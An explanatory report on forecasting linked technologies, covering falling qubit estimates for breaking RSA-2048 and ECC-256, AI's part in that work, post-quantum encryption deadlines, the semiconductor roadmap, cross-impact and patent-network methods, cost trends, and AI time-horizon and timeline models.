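Much of the fall in the number of qubits needed came from accepting a longer running time. The 2019 machine would use 160 million qubit-hours (20 million qubits for eight hours). Gidney's more exact figures for 2025, about 898,000 qubits for just under five days, come to 107 million qubit-hours. A hundred thousand qubits for a month would be about 72 million. Over the three estimates, the number of qubits fell 200-fold, while the qubit-hours about halved. A smaller machine may still be possible years earlier, because large ones are hard to build.

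The smallest machines would be slow. Physics World reports that Oratomic's 10,000-qubit design would take three years to break ECC-256 and 120 years to break RSA-2048.

The assumptions about hardware matter just as much. In 2025 Gidney saw no way to cut the number of qubits by another factor of ten without changing those assumptions. Nine months later Webster and colleagues at Iceberg got the number below 100,000 by changing them. Google's quantum researchers note in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) that Iceberg's design connects each qubit to ten others, and that its codes still lack extensive simulations and efficient decoders. They think a machine with half a million qubits and simple connections is probably a more feasible way to break ECC-256.

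Iceberg's low figure also doesn't apply to every kind of hardware. Webster and colleagues estimate that a machine using atoms, with a cycle time of one millisecond, would need 9.5 million qubits to break RSA-2048 in a month. Cain and colleagues estimate that about a hundredth as many would be enough for a 97-day attack, because they assume denser error-correcting codes and many operations at once.

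Low figures also appeared as early as 2021, when Gouzien and Sangouard estimated that 13,436 qubits could factor an RSA-2048 number in 177 days, if the machine also had a special kind of quantum memory. In October 2026, *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) gave figures of 22,593 qubits and 3.14 days, using superconducting qubits designed to make one type of error very rare. Comparing such numbers across different hardware can create the appearance of a trend.

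### How much of the fall was due to AI?

People made the best-documented reduction, from 20 million qubits to under one million. Gidney credits three methods. The first, from Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher, replaces calculations on very large numbers with calculations on their remainders after division by thousands of small primes. This needs far fewer logical qubits but originally took about 2 trillion Toffoli gates, the operations that account for much of the running time. Gidney reduced the number of gates to 6.5 billion. The second stores each idle logical qubit in 430 physical qubits instead of 1,352. The third uses fewer resources to prepare the special quantum states that Toffoli gates consume.

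The Iceberg estimate depends on codes that store many logical qubits in one block. Webster and colleagues attribute the saving to these codes and to new ways of calculating with them.

AI played a larger part in Oratomic's result. *AI Helped Spark a Quantum Breakthrough. The World 'Is Not Prepared'* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that the team's key algorithms at first performed about 1,000 times worse than in the final version. Robert Huang, a team member, then used OpenEvolve, a tool that uses language models to propose changes to a program and keeps the best ones. Huang thinks the researchers would otherwise have tried a few ideas and given up. The team spent months checking what the AI had found. John Preskill, another member, said people still drove the research by asking the right questions.

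This is the strongest evidence that AI has changed the outlook for a quantum computer. But the paper doesn't mention the AI, so readers can't tell how much of the reduction in qubits came from it. Another group might also have found similar algorithms without AI a year or two later.

AI's contribution is easier to measure in quantum circuits, the step-by-step instructions that the computer would follow. *Leveraging verifiable structure in quantum circuits to find more efficient compilations* (Khattar, Rubin and colleagues, 2026) explains why such circuits suit AI. An ordinary computer can't simulate most quantum circuits with more than about 40 qubits, but the most resource-intensive parts of many algorithms use only operations that it can check on sample inputs. If a circuit passes 10,240 random tests, its true failure rate is almost certainly below 1%. An AI agent can therefore test one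 change after another quickly, whereas researchers working by hand often spent months on a single part.

In March 2026 Google announced an improved circuit for attacking elliptic-curve encryption but kept the details secret. It released its software for testing such circuits, which a public contest called ECDSA.Fail soon adopted. More than 100 people took part, most of them using AI agents and with no background in quantum computing. Long, Pender and colleagues (2026), in *ECDSA.Fail*, report that the contestants had cut the main score by 86.1% by late July. The score is the number of logical qubits multiplied by the number of Toffoli gates, so lower is better.

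The 86.1% is measured from the contest's own starting circuit, which was much worse than Google's. The best entry scored about half as much as Google's circuit. Long and colleagues also made a version that would fit into the full attack, which scored about a third below Google's. That version and Google's circuit still don't do exactly the same job, so even this comparison is rough.

In *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search for better quantum circuits for factoring RSA-2048, with a similar gain. They compared the results with Gidney's 2025 circuits.

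| | Gidney's circuits | With AI search | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest Toffoli gates | 4.49 billion | 0.96 billion | 78.6% |
| Fewest logical qubits | 1,323 | 1,306 | 1.3% |

The two records belong to different circuits, and the one with the fewest gates needs far more qubits. The largest saving comes from looking up values for many primes at once, an idea that two other researchers, Sharma and Lau, also explored at about the same time. AI has made the calculation much shorter but has hardly reduced the minimum number of logical qubits it needs.

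Suppose the number of qubits is the only obstacle, and the largest usable machine doubles in size every year. A tenfold cut in the number of qubits required would then bring the date forward by log₂(10), or 3.3 years. A cut from 1,323 to 1,306 would bring it forward by a week. Fewer gates would help somewhat more than that, because a shorter calculation has fewer chances to go wrong and may need less error correction.

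None of this work builds a quantum computer. Cain and colleagues report that experimenters have run error-corrected calculations on up to 500 atoms, and have trapped 6,100 atoms without using them for calculations. Their 97-day attack would need about 200 times as many working qubits as the best experiment so far. It also assumes that each cycle takes one millisecond, but cycles in recent experiments took several. Engineers still plan for large machines. *Quantum computers will not be that different* (September 2026), a blueprint for building a quantum computer at scale, assumed about a million physical qubits.

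Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia's new quantum layer cut Fermilab's design work*, describes software that lets researchers change an algorithm, an error-correcting code or the hardware and see how the other requirements change. The chief technology officer of Fermilab, a research laboratory, said that a team explored such combinations in three weeks, when the work would normally have taken about five months. The five-month figure is an estimate, and the article credits Nvidia's software rather than AI. The team was comparing designs in simulation, so the sevenfold gain applies to choosing a design and not to building it.

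### New dates for replacing encryption

On 25 March 2026 Google set 2029 as its target for moving to post-quantum cryptography, meaning encryption that should resist quantum computers. In *Quantum frontiers may be closer than they appear*, the company attributes the target to progress in quantum hardware and error correction, and to lower estimates of the resources needed for factoring. It does not mention AI, though AI could have contributed to the progress in error correction and the lower estimates. According to The Quantum Insider's *Google Shortens Timeline for Quantum-Safe Encryption Transition* (2026), Google previously had no official date and had said that it was following the US standards agency, NIST.

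Cloudflare, which secures a large share of internet traffic, links Google's decision to the advances at Google and Oratomic. Google announced the decision about a week before either paper appeared, although it would have known its own results. In April, Cloudflare moved its own deadline to 2029.

NIST's 2024 draft proposes later dates, discouraging vulnerable ciphers after 2030 and forbidding them after 2035. Long and colleagues still cited those dates in September 2026, along with federal guidance that calls for new digital signatures in sensitive government systems by 2031.

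Encryption needs to be replaced years before a quantum computer can break it, so a deadline for replacing it is not a forecast of when that computer will arrive. An attacker can copy encrypted messages today and read them once the machine exists, so secrets that must last ten years need protection ten years early. Replacing encryption across a large company also takes years. In 2025 Gidney supported NIST's dates even though he didn't expect a large enough machine by 2030, because he thought security shouldn't depend on slow progress. AI has probably helped make people prepare earlier by lowering some of the estimates they worry about, but that doesn't show that the machine itself will arrive earlier.

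### Time saved and ideas untested

Surveys cover many more fields than chips and quantum computing, but they record what scientists say about their work. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, they estimated that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week, or about 16% of a 45-hour week. They said they spend most of the saved time on more research.

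About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. One would expect backlogs to grow if AI speeds up thinking of ideas more than testing them. Suppose a laboratory comes up with ten good hypotheses a month and can test ten. If AI raises the number of hypotheses to 15 but doesn't increase the number of tests, the laboratory still gets ten results a month and its backlog grows by five.

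A laboratory that can test only ten hypotheses may still get better results if it can choose the ten most promising out of 15. A backlog is therefore a sign of a bottleneck in testing, but it doesn't prove that AI has done no good. Some of the backlog's growth may have other causes, such as cuts to a laboratory's staff, since the scientists surveyed reported changes but weren't compared with similar scientists who had no AI.

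Experiments are one likely bottleneck. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI has helped less in the laboratory than elsewhere. Cells still take time to grow, and someone has to run the equipment. Checking AI's output is another likely bottleneck. The scientists in the survey also wanted more help with this, and Oratomic's team spent months on verification.

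Scientists also tend to use AI where it already works well. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analyses about 207,000 research sessions. It finds that use is highest on tasks the model is good at, not the ones scientists consider hardest, according to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026). OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) examines messages from 1,819 academic scientists and finds that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use. Faster reading and writing frees time, but scientists waiting for a particle detector or a clinical trial will not get their answer much sooner.

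About 98% of the scientists who answered an OpenAI survey expect AI to speed up discovery in their own field, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026). OpenAI asked 250 people to imagine an important discovery that would take ten years without AI, then to estimate how long it would take with AI. Their answers are forecasts by people who know their fields well, but no one has yet observed how long any of those discoveries takes.

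## Why do links between technologies make timelines harder to forecast?

Forecasters often extend the past trend of a single technology. This is harder when the technology depends on others, because the forecaster also has to judge how the chances of success for each technology combine and how the people working on them will react to one another.

### When a product needs several parts

Suppose a product needs three parts, and each has a 50% chance of being ready by 2030. If the three chances are independent, the probability that all the parts are ready is 0.5³, or 12.5%. If either all the parts will be ready or none will, perhaps because all three depend on the same new material, the probability is 50%. When the product needs only one of the three parts, independence raises the probability instead, to 87.5% compared with 50%.

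| How the parts are related | All three needed | Any one would do |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| Ready together or not at all | 50% | 50% |

A forecaster can be exactly right about every part and still be wrong about the product by a factor of four. Past data are seldom enough to determine how closely the parts are related, because each part arrives only once.

Many products need more than three parts. ODNI's *Technology*, a forecast to 2040 from the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, credits the smartphone to decades of research on electronics, antennas, materials, batteries, telecommunications networks and user interfaces. If six independent parts each had a 90% chance of being ready by some date, the chance that all six would be ready is 53%.

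Average waiting times can mislead in the same way. Suppose each of three independent parts takes five years on average, and its chance of arriving in the next year is always the same, however long engineers have already worked on it. Statisticians call this an exponential distribution. The first part arrives after an average of 5/3 years, the next takes another 5/2 years and the last another 5. The average wait for all three is

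5/3 + 5/2 + 5 ≈ 9.2 years

A forecaster who expected the product in five years because each part takes five years on average would be more than four years too early. If any one part were enough, the average wait would be 1.7 years.

The timeline is hard to forecast mostly because forecasters don't know how the parts are related. If a single event would make all three possible at once, the average wait falls back to five years. Needing three parts instead of one widens the range of likely dates only slightly, raising the standard deviation from 5 years to 5.8.

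### One wrong belief, many wrong dates

In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra published Bio Anchors, a forecast of AI. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train AGI and how quickly AI companies' access to computation was growing. The resulting forecast centred on the 2050s. According to the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026), most people in the debate now expect AGI between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

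Cotra's forecasts of company spending and computing prices were close. An essay quoted in a discussion of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* attributes most of the error in Cotra's timeline to software. Cotra assumed that AI software would become 30% more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 200%. The low estimate came mainly from one paper, which measured progress on matching AlexNet. Later research found that the apparent speed of progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks.

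Misjudging how fast software improves can shift an AGI forecast by more than a decade. Suppose AGI requires 10 orders of magnitude more effective compute than companies have today, and the computing power they use for training doubles every year. If software improves by 30% a year, effective compute grows 2.6-fold a year and AGI takes 24 years. If software improves by 200% a year (that is, triples), effective compute grows sixfold a year and AGI takes 13 years. Someone who used the slower rate when the faster one was correct would also forecast AI-designed medicines or robot-built factories about 11 years too late.

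*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply to the essay, argues that the serious mistake was Cotra's estimate of how much computation AGI would need. Either mistake would carry over into the forecast date of every later technology that depends on AGI.

Asking more people doesn't remove a shared error. Suppose each forecaster's error has a standard deviation of σ years, and any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of ρ. The average of *n* forecasts then has a standard deviation of

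σ · √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

If each forecast's error has a standard deviation (σ) of six years and the errors are independent, the average of nine forecasts has an error with a standard deviation of two years. If the correlation between the errors (ρ) is 0.5, perhaps because the forecasters all read the same paper, that figure is about 4.5 years, and adding more forecasts cannot reduce it below about 4.2.

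People inside an industry can pass on errors too. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year, which became known as Moore's law. *Establishing Moore's Law* (Mollick, 2006) describes how he revised the forecast in 1975. Much of the progress had come from packing circuits more cleverly, and Moore thought a new kind of memory, the charge-coupled device, would use up most of the remaining room for such improvements. He therefore expected growth to slow by 1980 to a doubling every two years.

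The new memories failed because natural background radiation disturbed them, and growth slowed almost at once. Doubling every year from 1975 to 1980 would have meant a 32-fold increase, while doubling every two years gives less than a sixfold increase. Moore predicted the new pace correctly but expected it to begin later than it did, so he overestimated the number of components. At least one article in *Science* reused the faulty prediction.

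### Feedback and late evidence

Feedback turns small errors in the estimated strength of a link into large errors in forecast dates. In the earlier example of two technologies that speed each other up, raising the strength of the links from 0.4 to 0.6 cut the wait for a thousandfold gain from 33 years to 17. The effect is much larger for more distant goals. The same change cuts the wait for a tenfold gain only from 8.6 years to 6.9, but the wait for a millionfold gain from 99 years to 25.

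Time lags delay the evidence that might correct a wrong estimate of a link's strength. Suppose a company starts a new chip every January, and each chip takes 24 months to design and 12 months to manufacture and test. From January 2026, AI halves the design time of new projects. The chip started in 2024 still arrives in January 2027, as usual. The chips started in 2025 and 2026 then arrive together in January 2028, so anyone who judged by finished chips would see nothing unusual for two years.

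The company's own engineers would know much sooner. Moore had this advantage in 1965. The last point on the graph behind the original prediction was a chip that Moore's employer, Fairchild, had not yet released. Moore told Mollick that working inside the industry gave "a year or two" of advance knowledge.

### Rivals who hide and rivals who react

Secrecy keeps this advance knowledge from outsiders. In the earlier race model, a firm needed ten years on average to finish a product with the old method and four with the new one. If an outsider thinks there is a 25% chance that a firm has secretly found the new method, the average wait is 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 10, or 8.5 years. That estimate is 4.5 years above the true average if the firm has the new method and 1.5 years below it if the firm doesn't. Studying the firm's published results won't help if they look the same either way.

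A forecast can also change the race it describes. Suppose a forecaster correctly estimates that a technology is ten years away at current spending. A government reads the forecast, fears that a rival will get there first and doubles its research budget. If this makes research 50% faster, the technology arrives in 6.7 years, and the forecast turns out to be wrong because the government acted on it. The Defense Science Board's 1987 warning, which helped the chipmakers' consortium SEMATECH win federal funding, may have worked in the same way.

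A forecast can also be self-fulfilling. Flamm (2004), in *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*, interprets Moore's law up to the 1980s this way. Each company expected its competitors to release new chips on Moore's schedule, so it had to keep to it too, even if a slower pace would have been more profitable for all of them.

### When links make dates steadier

When an upstream technology improves at a regular rate, companies that depend on it can plan around that rate. Mollick plotted 43 memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s and found that their density doubled about every 26 months. This trend accounted for 76% of the variation. A computer maker planning a model for four years later could therefore expect memory about 3.6 times as dense.

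Chip progress was steady partly because it had several sources. Flamm reports that, by Moore's accounting, the number of components on a chip rose about 65,000-fold between 1960 and 1975. Finer features contributed a factor of 32, larger chips a factor of 20 and cleverer design a factor of about 100. When one source yielded less, engineers could rely more on the others. Similarly, when EUV lithography was years late, chipmakers got more out of older machines.

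Competition also kept the pace regular. In the late 1970s, most American firms tried to build features meant for the next generation of memory into their 64-kilobit chips, and ran into delays. Japanese firms improved their previous designs instead and reached the market almost two years earlier. Mollick argues that in the years before foreign competition, the American delays would have postponed the whole generation. With more firms trying different approaches, at least one was more likely to be on time. For example, if two groups of firms each have an independent 70% chance of being on time, the chance that at least one is on time is 91%.

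Moore's law was less regular than its reputation suggests. Moore changed the doubling time from one year to two, and others later settled on 18 months. His 1975 graph also left out chips from 1965 to 1968, because he could find few that came close to the limit of what factories could make. Including chips from those years would have made the line look much less smooth.

### How the semiconductor roadmap worked

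By the 1990s, a new generation of chips needed lithography machines, materials and many other kinds of equipment to be ready at the same time. A supplier that finished early might have no customers, and a late one could delay everyone else.

In 1992 SEMATECH set out to shorten the interval between chip generations from three years to two. Each generation made the smallest features about 30% narrower, which halved the area of each component (0.7² ≈ 0.5). *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination* (Flamm, 2009) describes how chipmakers and their suppliers drew up a common "roadmap". They listed the technologies that future chips would need, agreed when each had to be ready, and put more research into likely "showstoppers". A law from the 1980s made this open coordination possible by giving registered research consortia limited protection from antitrust cases.

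Hundreds of people from companies, universities and government worked on the early American roadmap, according to *International Technology Roadmaps* (2004). The effort became international at the end of the 1990s, with industry associations from the United States, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Kahng reports in *The ITRS Design Technology and System Drivers Roadmap* that by 2013 it had 16 working groups and well over 1,000 contributors. The contributors looked 15 years ahead because it could take that long to find a technology and prepare it for production. The roadmap's tables marked in red any requirement that nobody knew how to meet, and engineers called these entries "red bricks". Government agencies and research consortia used the roadmap to decide what to fund.

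In the three-part example, directing effort towards the unfinished parts makes the completion date earlier and easier to predict. Suppose that whenever one part is ready, its researchers move to the remaining parts and are just as productive there. The average wait for the next part then stays at 5/3 years, so all three parts are ready after 5 years on average instead of 9.2. The standard deviation falls from 5.8 years to 2.9. Real researchers can't switch fields so easily, and the roadmap's planners could not order anyone to move, but even a partial shift towards the bottleneck would bring some of both benefits.

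### Did the roadmap predict progress or produce it?

Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* notes that new generations have generally reached production ahead of the roadmap's dates. The 1994 edition kept the old three-year interval between generations, but the next one, with features of 250 nanometres, arrived a year early. The 1997 edition adopted a two-year interval. The planners proposed a return to a slower cycle in the 1999 edition, but chipmakers ignored them.

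If the cost of a transistor halves with each generation, shortening the interval between generations from three years to two speeds up the fall in cost from about 21% a year to about 29%. Flamm (2018) concludes in *Measuring Moore's Law* that coordination apparently did speed up the industry for more than a decade. Flamm is not a detached observer, having been one of the officials who encouraged SEMATECH to become international, but was cautious in the earlier paper, writing that it may be impossible to separate the effect of the coordination itself from the effect of announcing targets that suppliers believed.

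The acceleration has other explanations. Korean and Taiwanese firms were adding to the competition. Intel also had its own reason to hurry, because by 1991 its manufacturing was up to three years behind the memory makers'. It moved to a new generation every two years and caught up in 1997. The failed attempt to slow down in 1999 also suggests that competition set much of the pace. Flamm explains that no firm could safely slow down while its rivals might continue at full speed.

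A more general objection is that Moore's law never depended on people believing in it. Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* reports Rhines's view that the law is one case of a learning curve, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage as experience grows. The same curve fits vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits. But a learning curve links cost to the amount produced, so how much costs fall each year depends on how fast production grows. If costs fall by 25% with every doubling of total production, they fall by 25% a year when production doubles annually and by only 13% a year when it doubles every two years. How fast firms expand production depends partly on what they expect, so the learning curve doesn't rule out a self-fulfilling forecast.

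The roadmap's figures for clock speed, a processor's cycles per second, are the clearest sign that it was partly a plan. In 2001 the contributors expected clock speed to rise by 17% a year. In 2007 they cut this to 8%, because faster chips would have used too much power, and by 2013 they were moving towards 4%. Over 15 years, these rates give increases of 10.5-fold, 3.2-fold and 1.8-fold. Actual speeds were already levelling off when the contributors chose 8%. Kahng reports that they avoided forecasting zero growth because they feared it would stall innovation that other kinds of chip needed.

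A shared plan can also spread a mistake. When the planners lowered the planned growth of clock speed in 2007, the group responsible for transistors could lower its own target from 17% to 13% a year. It later found that even 13% would make transistors leak too much current. Planning also could not bring an uneconomic technology into use. Intel had expected larger, 450-millimetre silicon wafers to cut costs at the 22-nanometre generation, but it began making that generation without them in 2012, and nobody had introduced them by 2017.

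### How the roadmap ended

Intel and other companies reportedly left the roadmap around 2012. The two-year cycle ended in 2014, according to Flamm, and by 2018 Intel's interval between generations was approaching four years. In the roadmap's final edition, published in 2016, the industry expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2021, MIT Technology Review reported, although the previous edition had shown them continuing to shrink.

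By then only a few companies were still developing the most advanced manufacturing methods. With so few left, each had its own secret roadmap and little reason to compare plans with its rivals, according to Semiconductor Digest. The engineering association IEEE started a successor that covers whole computer systems as well as chips, and IEEE's *IRDS Roadmap* lists an update for 2025. But outside forecasters can no longer read the leading chipmakers' own target dates in a shared document.

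## How do forecasters handle linked technologies, and how well does it work?

Forecasters outside the leading companies have to estimate the links between technologies themselves. Some ask experts how one event would change the odds of another. Others use patents, past costs, or equations that model feedback loops in AI.

### How one event changes the odds of another

Theodore Gordon and H. Hayward described cross-impact analysis in *Initial Experiments with the Cross-Impact Matrix Method of Forecasting* (1968). The forecaster lists the events that matter, gives each one a probability, and judges how much each event would raise or lower the chance of every other. A computer then runs through the list many times. In each run, it randomly determines whether an event happens, adjusts the probabilities of the rest, and moves on to the next event. The share of runs in which an event happens becomes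 its revised probability.

Suppose event A is the arrival of a cheap new battery, and event B is the widespread use of delivery drones. A forecaster gives A a probability of 0.4. The same forecaster thinks B has a probability of 0.7 if the battery arrives and 0.2 if it doesn't. The overall probability of B must then be

0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40

A forecaster who also gives B a probability of 0.6 is inconsistent. Changing only the 0.7 can't fix this, because it would have to become 1.2. Raising the battery's probability to 0.8 would work, and so would raising the drones' chance without the battery from 0.2 to about 0.53. The arithmetic shows that at least one of the judgements is wrong, but not which.

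The number of judgements grows quickly with the number of events. Ten events require 90 judgements about pairs, and 30 require 870. Even then, judgements about pairs don't show what happens when three events occur together. The probabilities can also be consistent with one another and still be wrong. Gordon and Hayward tried their method on the American decision to deploy the Minuteman missile, but they already knew the outcome.

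In a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, the AI evaluation nonprofit METR (2025) used questions of this kind to ask 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) how fast AI would progress under several hypothetical conditions. Such answers show what people believe about a link, but 18 opinions are weak evidence that the belief is right.

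### Forecasting from the patent network

Patents allow a proper test, as when Acemoglu and colleagues used earlier patents to predict later ones. Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020), in *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics*, did this with nearly 10 million American patents from 1836 to 2017, in about 650 fields. In their model, the growth rate of field *i* is

*gi* = *ai* + β · Σ *Wij* · *gj*

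Here *ai* is the contribution of growing research effort in the field itself, *Wij* is the share of the field's citations that go to field *j*, and β measures how much growth in the cited fields matters. The sum includes the field's citations to itself.

In one of their examples, two fields each take half of their knowledge from the other, and β is 0.5. The first field grows at 2.75% a year and the second at 4.25%. If research effort in the first field starts to grow twice as fast, the first field's growth rises to 4.25% and the second's to 4.75%, even though research effort in the second field grows no faster than before.

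Pichler and colleagues fitted the model to data from 1947 to 2002, then forecast the number of patents in each field for every year to 2017. On average, the error was about 20 percentage points smaller with the network than with standard forecasts, which extend each field's own history. For a field that produced 1,000 patents, a gain of that size would cut a miss of 500 to 300.

These forecasts used no data from after 2002, so the gain shows that links between technologies provide information as well as create uncertainty. A field's own record is short and noisy, but the records of the fields it draws on contain further evidence about where it is heading. A forecaster who treats each field separately ignores this evidence.

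When Pichler and colleagues supplied the actual later growth of the related fields, the average gain rose to 28 points. Real forecasters can't know that growth in advance, but the result suggests that it helps to forecast the upstream technology carefully first, as von Neumann's committee did when it estimated the weight of future warheads before judging the missile.

The results varied widely by field. With only the information available in 2002, the network forecasts were better in 63% of fields and significantly worse in 18%. The links between fields do seem to matter, because growth rates in connected fields moved together, and the correlation almost vanished when Pichler and colleagues shuffled the connections at random. Some of the gain may still come from averaging, since combining many noisy histories gives a steadier estimate even if the links matter little.

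The estimated β is 0.85 to 0.94. Growth in this model would keep accelerating if β were above 1, so the patent network as a whole appears to be below the threshold for runaway growth, though not far below. The model takes the list of fields as given, so it can't forecast a field that doesn't exist yet. Like the other patent studies, it doesn't measure performance.

### Extending trends in cost

Costs are closer to what most forecasters want to know. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied 53 technologies whose costs tended to fall by a constant percentage each year, with random shocks. This pattern generalises Moore's law beyond chips. They made forecasts from many past dates, using the data available at each date, and compared the errors with what the theory predicts.

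In the simplest version, the shocks in different years are independent. If σ is the size of a typical yearly shock, the error of a forecast τ years ahead has a standard deviation of

σ · √(τ + τ²/*m*)

where *m* is the number of years of past data. The first term comes from future shocks. The second comes from the chance that the forecaster has misjudged the trend, and it grows faster because a wrong trend does more harm every year.

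If a technology's cost has fallen by about 10% a year for 20 years, with yearly shocks of about 15%, the central forecast is that it will cost 37% of today's price in ten years, with roughly a two-thirds chance of a cost between 21% and 66%. Farmer and Lafond's own version also allows a shock in one year to affect the next. After rescaling, the forecast errors for very different technologies followed the same distribution, so forecasters can use past errors across many technologies to judge how far to trust a forecast for one of them.

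Forecast errors for different technologies can follow the same distribution without being correlated. Solar panels and batteries might be equally hard to forecast, yet one might turn out cheaper than forecast and the other more expensive. Anyone planning an energy system that needs both has to know how their errors are related.

In *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition* (2022), Way and colleagues applied this kind of forecast to solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers, which make hydrogen from water. They assumed that costs fall as total production grows, a pattern known as a learning curve or Wright's law. A system with more solar and wind power needs more storage, so in their fast scenario production of all these technologies rises and their costs fall together. They concluded that a fast transition would probably save trillions of dollars compared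 with continuing to rely on fossil fuels.

Their scenarios therefore include a link through demand. Separately, a shortage of a metal that two technologies both need, or a rise in interest rates, could cause correlated forecast errors. If an energy system spends equally on two technologies and the error on each has a standard deviation of 40%, the standard deviation of the error on the total is about 28% when the errors are independent, 35% when their correlation is 0.5, and 40% when they are always equal.

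Using both Moore's law and Wright's law is a limited safeguard, because their forecasts usually miss in the same direction and by similar amounts, according to *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017). When production grows at a steady percentage rate, the two laws give nearly the same forecast. The forecasts diverge when production suddenly speeds up or slows down. Wright's law then implies that buying more of a technology will make its price fall sooner, while Moore's law implies that buying more has no effect on when the price falls.

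### The length of tasks that AI can do

The best-known trend for AI is in METR's "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In a January update, METR (2026) reported that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in November, with public models reaching up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. A hundredfold increase takes almost four years at the older pace and two years at the newer one.

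The measure has several weaknesses. As of January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated how long the rest take. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks that take people half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and some earlier progress may have looked faster than it was. Above half an hour, difficulty rises more regularly with task length, so this flaw matters less for recent models.

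The tasks also favour work that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. If people still have to choose what to investigate, that step may limit how much AI can speed up AI research, however long the coding tasks it can complete.

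Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the trend with figures for work inside AI companies. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the horizon implied by benchmarks was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Gaps of that size are a little over five doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at the November pace. Real work would trail the benchmarks by that long if the gap stayed constant, but Naam finds that it widened at OpenAI between June and October, which would mean the delay is growing.

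Forecasters also depart from the trend, and their own forecasts are sometimes inconsistent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. When the survey began, the best model had an 80% time horizon of 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling about every seven months. At that pace, the horizon would reach eight hours around September 2027, but the median expert didn't expect this until 2030, and the median superforecaster until 2028.

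These are medians over many people, so individual experts were not necessarily inconsistent, and some may have expected a slowdown. Still, a cross-impact exercise reveals this kind of mismatch. Before the survey closed, METR measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

### Models of AI with feedback

Forecasters who extend a trend assume that the forces behind it won't change. If AI is starting to do AI research, past growth may be a poor guide, so some forecasters include AI's contribution to its own development in their equations.

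Epoch AI's GATE (2025) puts AI into a model of the whole economy. In the model, companies invest in chips and software research, which raises effective compute. More effective compute lets AI take over a larger share of tasks, output grows, and some of the extra output pays for more chips and research. The forecast dates depend heavily on how much effective compute AI needs to do every task and how much the remaining human tasks limit output, and neither is well measured.

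The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) focuses on research inside AI companies. One of its milestones is the "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original version of the model used METR's time horizon to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would require.

That version had 33 parameters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which presents a model with eight, suggests that one of the 33 could by itself move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the last.

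An example shows why that one parameter has so much influence. Suppose full automation requires a time horizon of 100 working years, or 200,000 hours. Reaching that from 27 hours takes about 13 doublings, or just under four years at a steady 3.6 months each. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the total falls to a little over two years, and if each takes 10% more, it rises to more than seven. The 100-year figure is also arbitrary, since nobody knows what time horizon would be enough.

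For this reason Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added other ways of setting the requirement in August. Their favourite uses coding "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. With no AI the uplift is 1, so they assume that the part above 1 doubles at a steady rate. The time until the automated coder is then

doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

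Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. The part of the uplift above 1 therefore has to grow 19-fold, from 1 to 19, which takes 21 months and gives a date of May 2028. The table changes one estimate at a time.

| Change | Automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift now is 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Uplift now is 4 | September 2027 |
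| Doubling time is 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Uplift needed is 32 | September 2028 |

The range of 1.2 to 4 for present uplift is realistic. An earlier METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff survey gave a figure of 4, which is probably too high. The main attraction of the method is that the required uplift matters less than the required time horizon did in the original version.

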